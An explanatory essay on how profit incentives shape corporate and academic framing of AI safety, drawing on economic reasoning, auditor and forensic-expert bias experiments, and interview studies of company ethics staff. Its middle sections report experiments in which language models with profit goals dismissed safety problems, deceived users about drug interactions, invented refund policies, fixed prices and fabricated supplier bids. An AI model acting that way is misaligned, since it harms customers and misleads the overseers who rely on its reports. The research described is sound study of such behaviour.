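# How Profit Incentives Shape the Framing of AI Safety in Companies and Universities

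## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. The companies that build and sell these systems do much of this work, and universities that receive money, computing power or data from them do some of the rest. Critics hold that financial interests determine which dangers these institutions take seriously and how they talk about them. The companies describe their aims differently. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the stated missions of three leading developers: Google DeepMind aims to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

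### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that institutions judge AI risk mainly by its effect on profit or funding. Robert Armstrong made a version of this claim in his April 2026 Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies*, writing that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI, expect a high return, and will push aside an executive whose caution costs them too much. Armstrong is sure that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is sincere about avoiding harm, but still calls Amodei's words "just noise".

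Meredith Whittaker makes the charge as a former insider. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, while working at Google, which she quit in 2019. She said the company had retaliated against her activism and forced her to give up her work on AI ethics, according to Time's profile *Meredith Whittaker*; Google denied retaliating. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." She is now president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024), she told Axios that the cost of training AI models puts companies under "deep pressure" to earn a return, and that Signal is a nonprofit because a for-profit Signal would probably have had to weaken its privacy guarantees. The summary of Nick Couldry's Jacobin essay, *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026),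 describes AI as a power "driven solely by profit-seeking".

The weak claim is that profit, alongside other motives, shifts which risks get attention, discussion and resources. Whittaker made a similar point while still at Google. In a conference remark that appears in the AI Now Institute's *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?*, she acknowledged that people in the industry saw the problems and wanted to fix them, and blamed the drive for profit for the slow pace of change. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise counts financial interests among the causes of quarrels between camps of AI researchers, but calls it simplistic to treat those interests as the only cause. Hardly anyone would deny the weak claim outright, so the interesting question is how large the shift is.

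Armstrong's argument also shows why motive and effect need separate evidence. If investors replace overcautious executives, a company can put revenue first even though everyone in it cares about safety, so proof that a chief executive is sincere would not refute Armstrong's prediction. A company may also adopt a good safeguard for purely selfish reasons, and its users are just as safe.

### Framing, AI safety and responsible AI

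Framing is the choice of which risks to name, what to present as their causes, whom to hold responsible and what to count as a remedy. The idea comes from communication research. The standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), is that to frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a treatment.

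Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, 22% chose it. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people seldom think of a missing cause or remedy themselves.

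In AI, for example, fake sexual images of real people can be described as "misuse by bad actors", in which case the remedy is to ban those users. They can also be described as the result of a company's decision to release an image generator without adequate safeguards. The remedy is then to hold back the product, which costs the company far more. Both descriptions can be accurate.

The term "AI safety" can itself be framed in different ways. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish a broad conception, which covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, from a narrower one that many people in the field use in practice, which centres on catastrophes caused by future systems. California SB 53 (2025; copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents) sets numerical thresholds for the narrow sense. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single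 incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Responsible AI, often called AI ethics, is company work on harms from AI products, such as unfairness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective inside the machine, while ethics researchers trace it to the society and institutions around the machine. Ethics researchers therefore look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say.

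The two fields rarely discuss each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, who use "responsible AI" more widely as a name for both, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each side, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Most papers in most fields ignore the neighbours, so the number is no proof of hostility. It does mean that a company's choice of which field to pay for goes a long way towards settling which harms its researchers look at. (Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind as one of her affiliations, which is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense: a stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does.)

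### Why a profit-seeking company tracks its own losses

A small calculation shows the mechanism behind both claims. Suppose an accident would cost society 1,000 units and the company that caused it 100. A safeguard costs 20 and lowers the chance of the accident by 5 percentage points. The safeguard is worth 50 to society (5% of 1,000), well above its cost, but only 5 to the company (5% of 100), so a company that cares only about profit would not buy it.

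Now let bad press and lawsuits raise the company's loss to 500. The safeguard becomes worth 25 to the company, and the company buys it. In general the company adopts a safeguard when

reduction in probability × company's own loss > cost of the safeguard

and with these numbers the decision flips once the company's loss passes 400. The harm to society is 1,000 throughout and never enters the company's sum. So a profit-seeking company can take a risk very seriously, study it with care and spend heavily on it. But its effort follows the losses it would bear itself.

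The claim therefore predicts that companies will neglect harms that fall on outsiders or are hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, seeing one another's answers between rounds. They also saw a mismatch between risk and responsibility, judging AI users and the general public most vulnerable but giving AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for prevention.

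The gap is wider for very large accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth 300 could cause an accident that would cost society 100,000, the same safeguard would be worth 5,000 to society but at most 15 to the company, which would turn it down again. The threat of lawsuits can therefore be enough to make a company guard against ordinary accidents but not catastrophic ones.

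Competition also changes the calculation. If the safeguard delays a product and the company loses 10 in sales to a rival, its cost rises from 20 to 30, and even the company that faced a loss of 500 declines the safeguard. The 10 is hardly a loss to society, since the rival gains it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI companies, some of which are spending cash quickly, falling behind competitors probably seems more pressing than a rare liability claim. Large sums are at stake. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years.

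Some harms are a source of revenue rather than accidents. O'Reilly (2024) argues in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that such harms are predictable even when the technology is not, and cites Amazon's product search as a precedent. In O'Reilly's research, the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own quality measures. Amazon replied that the research misrepresented and overstated limited data.

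Profit can also motivate companies to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for the accidents, and each gains an edge by having fewer of them, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. Because bargaining gives it only part of what its customers save, it may invest too little. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where the cap on a company's losses would matter most.

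Armstrong's preferred remedy is more liability, which would raise the 100 in the example and bring the company's calculation closer to society's. Large enough penalties can do the same. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish required documents, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The law counts a developer as large once its yearly revenue passes $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue.

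### What profit means for a university

A university has no shareholders, so its closest equivalent to a profit incentive is the grants, gifts, access to data and models, and jobs for graduates that companies can give or withhold. Access and jobs barely appear in a university's accounts. A professor who takes no company money may still need a company's permission to study its system, and may have students who hope to work there.

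A company's funding of a study is a possible source of bias, but it doesn't prove that the results were biased. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The experts in the study placed most of the responsibility on AI developers and governments, which suits a bank that only uses AI. But they also named finance among the most vulnerable sectors, which the bank may not have welcomed. Research paid for by tobacco and drug companies gives good grounds for suspicion in general, but finding out whether funding affected a particular study requires comparing it with similar work that had other funders.

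### Rival explanations

Companies themselves attribute their framing of AI safety to sincere belief. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". They reason that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. Commercial success, they write, is "central to our mission", because it pays for research and brings influence over policy and industry norms. Anyone who believes this will seek revenue for the sake of safety, so we cannot determine Anthropic's motives from ordinary revenue-seeking.

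People may choose what to study based on their expertise and equipment rather than on profit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, independent researchers often lack the computing power and money to study how models are trained as effectively as company researchers can. A company that employs mostly machine-learning engineers may concentrate on training methods and leave effects on schools or labour markets to others, without considering sales.

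The law limits what a company can say and increasingly requires it to make disclosures. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, though they may redact trade secrets. It has no such requirement for discrimination or privacy, so a company that does only what the law requires will publish documents weighted towards catastrophe. But the law came too late to explain where that emphasis came from. According to its preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Those frameworks also differed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists discrimination among the risks in the frameworks of the chipmaker Nvidia and the developer Cohere, while most of the others concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own.

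Prestige can also draw researchers to a topic. Researchers in both companies and universities want citations, invitations and the respect of their colleagues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field help determine who counts as an expert and whom politicians consult. A company that hires the most admired researchers will also take on their interests.

### Observations that would tell them apart

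Most of what companies do fits all of these explanations. A chatbot that insults customers is bad for both the customers and sales, so fixing it doesn't show why the company cared. Decisions are informative when safety and revenue conflict, such as whether to delay a launch while a competitor ships, publish a finding that will make a profitable product look bad, or remove a feature that users like but that hurts some of them.

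| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit (strong claim) | Revenue usually wins such conflicts, whatever the staff believe | Repeated, expensive choices for safety with no likely payoff |
| Profit (weak claim) | Attention to a risk rises when the company's own loss from it rises | Attention stays put when that loss changes |
| Sincere belief | People held the view before they had a stake in it, and act on it when it costs them | Views that change with the employer |
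| Expertise and equipment | Companies study whatever suits their staff and machines, welcome or not | Neglect of a harm that the company's own people and data could easily examine |
| Legal limits | Topics and wording change when the law does | The same silence where the law permits disclosure |
| Prestige | Researchers without company money choose the same topics | Companies drop a prestigious topic once it threatens sales |

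*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes two of these comparisons to answer the charge that warnings of catastrophe are marketing. The first compares people who have a financial stake with people who don't. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The second compares the same people over time. Alexander says the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the belief did not begin as a sales pitch, but weaker evidence of what a company does when acting on the belief would be expensive. Money can also work by selection, since funders can support people who already sincerely hold a view the funders like.

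Evidence of neglect needs the same care. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a company declines to buy an available safeguard, but haste, ignorance and bad management also leave safeguards unused. To blame profit, one would want evidence that someone in the company had proposed the safeguard, and the reasons the people in charge gave for refusing it.

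Conflict cases have two weaknesses. First, a defender of the strong claim can redescribe any sacrifice as an investment in reputation, which would make the claim impossible to refute. Researchers can address this by asking what the decision-makers could reasonably have expected to earn back, and how soon. Second, outsiders mostly learn of conflicts from people who resigned, sued or leaked documents, and someone who won the argument for safety has little reason to do any of those things. A count of known cases will therefore probably make companies look worse than a full record would, though nobody can say by how much, because quiet decisions in favour of revenue also stay hidden.

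## Experiments that add a profit goal and measure the judgement of risk

Experiments avoid hidden cases because the researcher decides who has a stake in the answer and records every result. The researcher gives two groups the same evidence, gives one group a reason to prefer a particular conclusion, and compares their judgements. Psychologists and economists have long done this with people. More recently, researchers have done it with language models by writing a profit goal into the model's instructions.

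### People who work for one side

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company whose books they were checking had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but that difference could have been due to chance.

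The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it appeared even though there was no real client and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be wary of bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to bargain over the price of a fictional company. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the researchers would see. The researchers asked them to be impartial and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting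 and finance professors. Agents who had knowingly slanted their advice to suit the client therefore had a reason to give an unslanted estimate. The panel's value was $14 million, but the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

A reward for accuracy helps only if people can tell how far off they are, and these agents couldn't. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were. Moore and colleagues suggest that once someone has argued for a position, the arguments for it come to mind more easily than those against. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also traced negotiators'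 self-serving bias to their evaluating information selectively.

One reason for caution is that the reward was only three dollars, and a larger one might have made the agents try harder. Another is that the agents may have wanted their private estimates to match what they had just said in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals probably feel the same pressure more strongly.

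The form of payment made no detectable difference to the agents' private estimates. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could receive a bonus afterwards if the client chose to give one. Even the estimates of those on the flat fee shifted in their client's favour. The experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it provides stronger evidence that taking a side influences estimates than that pay does. A safety researcher at an AI company might therefore underrate the company's risks even on a fixed salary with no shares, and someone who works for a group campaigning against AI companies might likewise overrate them.

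Experienced professionals judging real cases also favoured the side they believed had hired them. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of sex offenders. All of them scored the same three main files for the same fee, but a lawyer told half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defence. On a widely used checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary error should produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

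The gap was smaller on a second, more structured scale that leaves less to the expert's judgement, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. Estimates of the risk from future AI systems rely heavily on judgement, so if the pattern carries over, they should be especially easy to sway. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not all of these experts showed bias.

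These experiments are good evidence that working for an interested party can shift a person's honest judgement, which is one part of the weak claim. They also make it harder to separate profit from sincere belief, since a sincere belief may have shifted towards the employer's interest. They give little support to the strong claim, because the auditors working for the company still rejected its accounting 71% of the time.

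### Language models with a profit instruction

Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) made a similar comparison with eight language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model played a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of household cleaning products, and reported to the company's chief financial officer and board. The model read one document containing a possible safety or compliance problem, along with company policies. One policy called for telling the board about safety trends that could foreshadow a serious incident.

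In a third of the trials, the model got no further guidance. In another third, the instructions included a paragraph that said, "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability," and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. The remaining trials used a longer version that also described the consequences of each mistake. With three sets of instructions, three documents, eight models and 50 repetitions of each combination, there were 3,600 trials.

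One of the three documents was a report on workplace accidents, which had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that four was still below the five that would require a report to the board, and that the company's accident rate for the year was slightly better than the industry average. A reasonable reader could be worried by the doubling or reassured by the coordinator. The other two documents also paired a troubling signal with an in-house expert who played it down.

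Three language models, one of which was also among the eight under test, then judged whether each answer had accepted the expert's reassurance without flagging the problem. The short profit instruction raised the share of such dismissals by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share of answers that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the costs on both sides reduced the effects, but dismissals still rose by 5.4 points and board recommendations still fell to 66.0%. In a further test with four models and documents from five other industries, dismissals rose from 53.8% to 65.8%.

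The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning more than 99% of the time, with or without the profit goal, but the goal changed how they used financial arguments. Without the goal, 56.0% of the reasoning texts gave a financial reason to escalate, for example that liability would cost far more than an investigation, and 24.2% gave a financial reason to dismiss the risk. With the goal, the figures were 46.1% and 36.1%. Even when told to maximise profit, the models therefore gave financial reasons to escalate more often than financial reasons to dismiss the risk.

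So calls this pattern motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. This interpretation may go too far, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how it reached its answer. The main result doesn't depend on the interpretation, because dismissals still rose by 6.7 points when the judges scored the answers again without seeing the reasoning.

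The effect varied widely between models. Dismissals rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly at all for models from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. With only eight models and such varied results, it is hard to predict how another model would behave, and in one of So's five statistical checks the effect fell just short of significance. All eight are much less capable than the models companies can buy now. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3.

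The average rise in dismissals also depends heavily on one document, the accident report. The three documents count equally, but dismissals rose by only 1.0 point on a report about near-accidents and had little room to rise on a document about chemical labelling, where the models mostly accepted the expert's view anyway. The fall in board recommendations is more robust, since it was 10.5 points even on the near-accident report.

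### Whether profit is special

In 3,240 further trials with four models, So removed the warning about over- and under-escalation and varied only the goal. This is how much dismissals rose compared with having no goal:

| Goal in the instructions | Change in dismissals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 |
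| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The figures for the stakeholder, profit-with-safety, and reasonable-diligence goals narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they don't clearly differ from the figure for the profit goal. The paper therefore treats most of these goals as profit-serving and argues that the direction of the goal drives the effect. The safety goal didn't make the models more cautious, which it should have done if they were only following instructions.

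It seems at least as plausible that a safety goal added little because the company's policies already called for caution, whereas any other goal made safety one consideration among several. "Reasonable diligence" is hard to see as a demand for profit. Language models may also slant their judgements towards whatever purpose they learn about. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* told models that their output would help predict stock returns or earnings, and their measures of sentiment and competition shifted towards that purpose, although these were supposed to be independent of it. On this reading, profit matters because it is the goal companies most often set, and a different goal could crowd out safety just as well.

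It is also unclear whether the extra dismissals were mistakes, because the experiment measures only how far judgement moved. The agents bargaining over a company could be judged against an expert valuation, but So chose documents on which competent reviewers could disagree. A board can't look into everything, and a sensible company might consider a referral rate of 74% too high.

### Stronger pressure and newer models

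*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested newer models as sales assistants, with instructions ranging from neutral to extreme. The extreme version made revenue the only measure of success and forbade caveats that might put off a buyer. Under it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 seriously harmed or deceived the user in none of the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 2%, and the other six models did so in 17% to 41%. Grok 4.1, for example, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Forbidding caveats is close to ordering a model to hide risks, so these rates probably reflect obedience more than judgement. But they varied widely under the same instruction, which suggests that a model's training matters a great deal.

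Models can also misbehave for profit without such an order. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told them to maximise profit, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). The researchers neither encouraged nor prohibited cheating. Some models invented company policies to avoid giving refunds, and some fixed prices with competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the much newer Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in a similar simulation while fabricating supplier bids. Every model in these simulations had the profit goal, so the results don't show how much of the misconduct the goal caused.

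### From models to managers

These findings don't transfer easily to the people who run AI companies. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Managers can refuse an order, warn a regulator or resign, but they also have a salary, a career and perhaps shares to protect, and one sentence in a prompt doesn't reproduce those pressures. The experiments with models could therefore overstate or understate how much profit incentives affect people.

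These experiments are more informative about companies that use such models to sort reports or advise on decisions. There, the instruction to pursue profit is the incentive, and it can reduce the number of warnings that reach the board even if nobody wants less caution. In that setting, So's results support the weak claim about effects, at least for some models and for ambiguous risks. Every model escalated unambiguous dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whether or not it had a profit goal.

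That last result doesn't refute the strong claim, because a company that cared only about profit would also want to hear about a fire hazard. Testing the claim requires a conflict between safety and revenue, which no participant in these experiments faced. Staff who argue for safeguards inside technology companies do face this conflict, and researchers have interviewed them about it.

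## How ethics staff in technology companies win support for their work

Most AI ethics staff in technology companies have no authority to stop a product, so they have to persuade the teams that build it. Their arguments are some of the most direct evidence of how companies frame AI risk in everyday decisions.

### Four interview studies

The earliest of four interview studies, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), dates from late 2019. The researchers interviewed 26 people, 21 of them based in the US, from 19 organisations, and sorted their answers into common, emerging and hoped-for practices. Eleven did ethics work on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often described employers that acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff made use of this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about …?", referring to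 the US investigative news organisation. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars in the field. They identified three obstacles for ethics staff. First, companies prioritised launch dates, so they were likely to reject advice that would delay a product. Second, companies rewarded teams for raising figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff rarely had a comparable figure of their own. Third, frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

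In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had led companies to put more into responsible AI. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in fields from healthcare to finance, who influenced their company's priorities for responsible AI or knew how it set them. All 16 named fear of bad press, and nearly all named the law. Good press seemed to matter little.

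For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of these companies required an ethics review before release, as they did for privacy and security. At one company with such procedures, a scientist who joined a major project to reduce its harms was still told, "You have 3 months before we ship," and that the findings wouldn't change the deadline. The title adapts the term "minimum viable product", which means the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Minimum viable ethics is the small set of measures that a company already has a reason to adopt because of the law, product quality or a public crisis.

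Between 2019 and 2023, then, at least some companies replaced volunteers with paid teams and formal procedures. The product teams kept the final say.

### Decoupling

Ali et al. and Ahlawat et al. both describe this situation as decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the result. For example, a school principal may announce a new teaching policy that teachers ignore in the classroom. In the second kind of gap, the teachers follow the policy but the pupils learn no more than before.

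An AI company may publish a principle of fairness without testing its products for bias, or test every product and still ship them all unchanged. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described a team that had built a measure of fairness into the company's A/B testing system, which shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Engineers could see the effect on fairness next to the effect on the business, but the participant said that getting the measure included was different from "having people take action on it."

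The second gap is harder for outsiders to spot because the company can truthfully say that it tests for bias. It arises because measuring a harm takes nothing away from the product, whereas fixing it may remove a feature or delay the launch. In one case, an ethics team working on a generative AI product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered these an exciting feature to sell, though it accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system.

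Decoupling can happen without anyone being insincere. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and said that fairness problems "rarely surface" there. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalise from, and poor communication in a huge company could explain their answers just as well as profit could, although product managers almost certainly know their company's launch dates and revenue targets.

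None of the four studies measured the gap. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest measuring it from inside a company by counting how often an update is approved despite exceeding a set limit for bias. That count would be much better evidence than interviews.

### Turning a concern into a business case

Since they can't give orders, ethics staff look for arguments that their colleagues already accept. A PhD student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product." In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, staff presented ethical concerns as legal requirements, product flaws or public relations crises. The legal argument worked best, and one participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of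 executive disgruntlement and disagreement."

Suppose a company is building a customer-service chatbot, and someone on its ethics staff worries that the businesses buying it will lay off their call-centre workers. She could first look for a law that would require the company to act. If the chatbot leaked personal data or treated customers differently by race, a company lawyer could insist on a fix, but few laws hold a software company responsible for its clients' layoffs.

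She could then present the problem as one of quality. Callers get angry when a chatbot can't help and no human is available, so the product team might agree to add a button that transfers them to a person. That could save a few jobs. But the team would have agreed to solve caller frustration, and would consider it solved once enough callers press the button and get an answer.

Her third option is to appeal to the company's concern for its reputation. Fear of an embarrassing newspaper story about mass layoffs might lead the company to pay for some retraining or to stop advertising the chatbot as a replacement for staff, but neither would save many jobs.

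Finally, she could ask for a measure that protects jobs directly, such as a limit on the share of calls the chatbot handles. Clients buy the chatbot to save on wages, so a limit would remove much of their reason to buy it. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a measure would seriously hurt the product and there is no legal risk in the near future, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

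So the business case changes the framing of the concern as well as the vocabulary. The stated harm shifts from workers to callers, and the remedy shrinks to something the company can sell. In a real example, a participant in Wang and colleagues' study wanted a product to be more transparent, while the team wanted as much data as possible. The participant argued that people would say more to a system they understood, giving the company more data. Users of such a product would get an explanation and give up more of their privacy.

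### Which concerns survive

The interviews give a rough idea of which concerns fit a business case and which don't.

| Concern | Company's own reason to act | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Existing law | Assessments of a product's effect on privacy gain support easily (Wang and colleagues) |
| Bias against groups of users | Civil rights law, bad press | Testing gains support (Wang and colleagues), but fixes that hurt the product seldom do (Ahlawat and colleagues) |
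| False or abusive chatbot answers | Customers avoid an unreliable product | Staff can present fixes as quality improvements (Ahlawat and colleagues) |
| Explaining a system's decisions and giving users control | Weak where no law requires it | Short of resources once teams moved to legal compliance (Ahlawat and colleagues) |
| Local civic content on a social network | Too few users to affect the main targets | The product team resisted (Ahlawat and colleagues) |
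| Accountability and effects on workers | Seldom any | Support is "murkier" (Wang and colleagues) |

The evidence in the last row is thin. It comes from one participant at a large manufacturer, who said privacy and fairness had succeeded because people already knew about them. A lack of tools could also explain the difference, since engineers have standard tests for bias but no comparable tests for a product's effect on jobs. Companies may therefore neglect effects on workers partly because they do not know what to measure.

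Other cases are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. Participants from different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI products came out were known before release, and that fixing them had not been a priority. The local civic project in the table was also a specific proposal from an engineer, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets. The company had the expertise but not enough reason of its own to use it. In defence of the early releases, some of the ethics staff agreed that a company can't anticipate every problem and has to see how people use a product.

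Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to refuse anything more. A record of refused proposals would therefore miss the concerns staff never raised and understate the effect of business priorities. Staff may also be too pessimistic, but they won't find out if they never mention ethics to product teams.

### What a business case can achieve

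Hardly anyone in these studies described a company as hostile to ethics work. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies are "rarely against" it but often neglect it when it competes with other demands. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly agreeable. Sam, a member of the ethics staff, said that nobody had been antagonistic and that the difficulty was the pressure to get the product out.

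Some companies treat responsible AI as a way to win customers. A participant from a bank told Wang and colleagues that customers would trust a bank less if it damaged its brand. Another, at a small company that makes hiring technology, said it would make no profit without earning the trust of underserved communities and of small businesses that can't afford biased systems. A third said a company without the resources to compete with the largest firms on generative AI can compete more easily on responsibility. But customers can seldom check what they are getting. Another participant said nobody agrees on how much is enough, so a company can claim to be responsible without doing much.

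A business case can also produce real safeguards. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of whole teams that reduced unfairness in online advert delivery because of existing or expected laws, and of harmful-content filters that every team in a company could use. Crises gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change products, and some of the changes lasted. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during periods such as elections, and it grew into a broader project.

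Moral arguments sometimes worked too, and one participant in Wang and colleagues' study found that they often persuaded colleagues. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, some executives paid for expensive projects, such as new datasets, and some pushed for safeguards that the heads of product didn't want. This counts against the strong claim, at least if it leaves no room for other motives. But participants in both studies said that ethics work shrank when money was tight, and several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were laid off before or after their interviews. One would expect this if companies valued ethics work but considered it optional.

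The main drawback of relying on a business case is that ethics staff carry the burden of proof. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned at a company that earned its money from user engagement. His team looked for evidence that the platform was causing real-world harm, so that it could argue for deliberately slowing some activity. To succeed, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it. This is the same calculation as in the safeguard example, except that ethics staff also had to prove the company's loss in advance. James didn't see anyone produce evidence that strong while he was there.

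Fear of bad press can also keep companies quiet about their ethics work. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said their company worked on responsible AI but was too frightened of criticism to talk about it or do anything visible. Companies in a hurry also choose quick fixes. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that one company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and that the list broke other systems. Blocking words for particular identities can protect a company from an embarrassing answer, but it can also make people with those identities invisible in the product.

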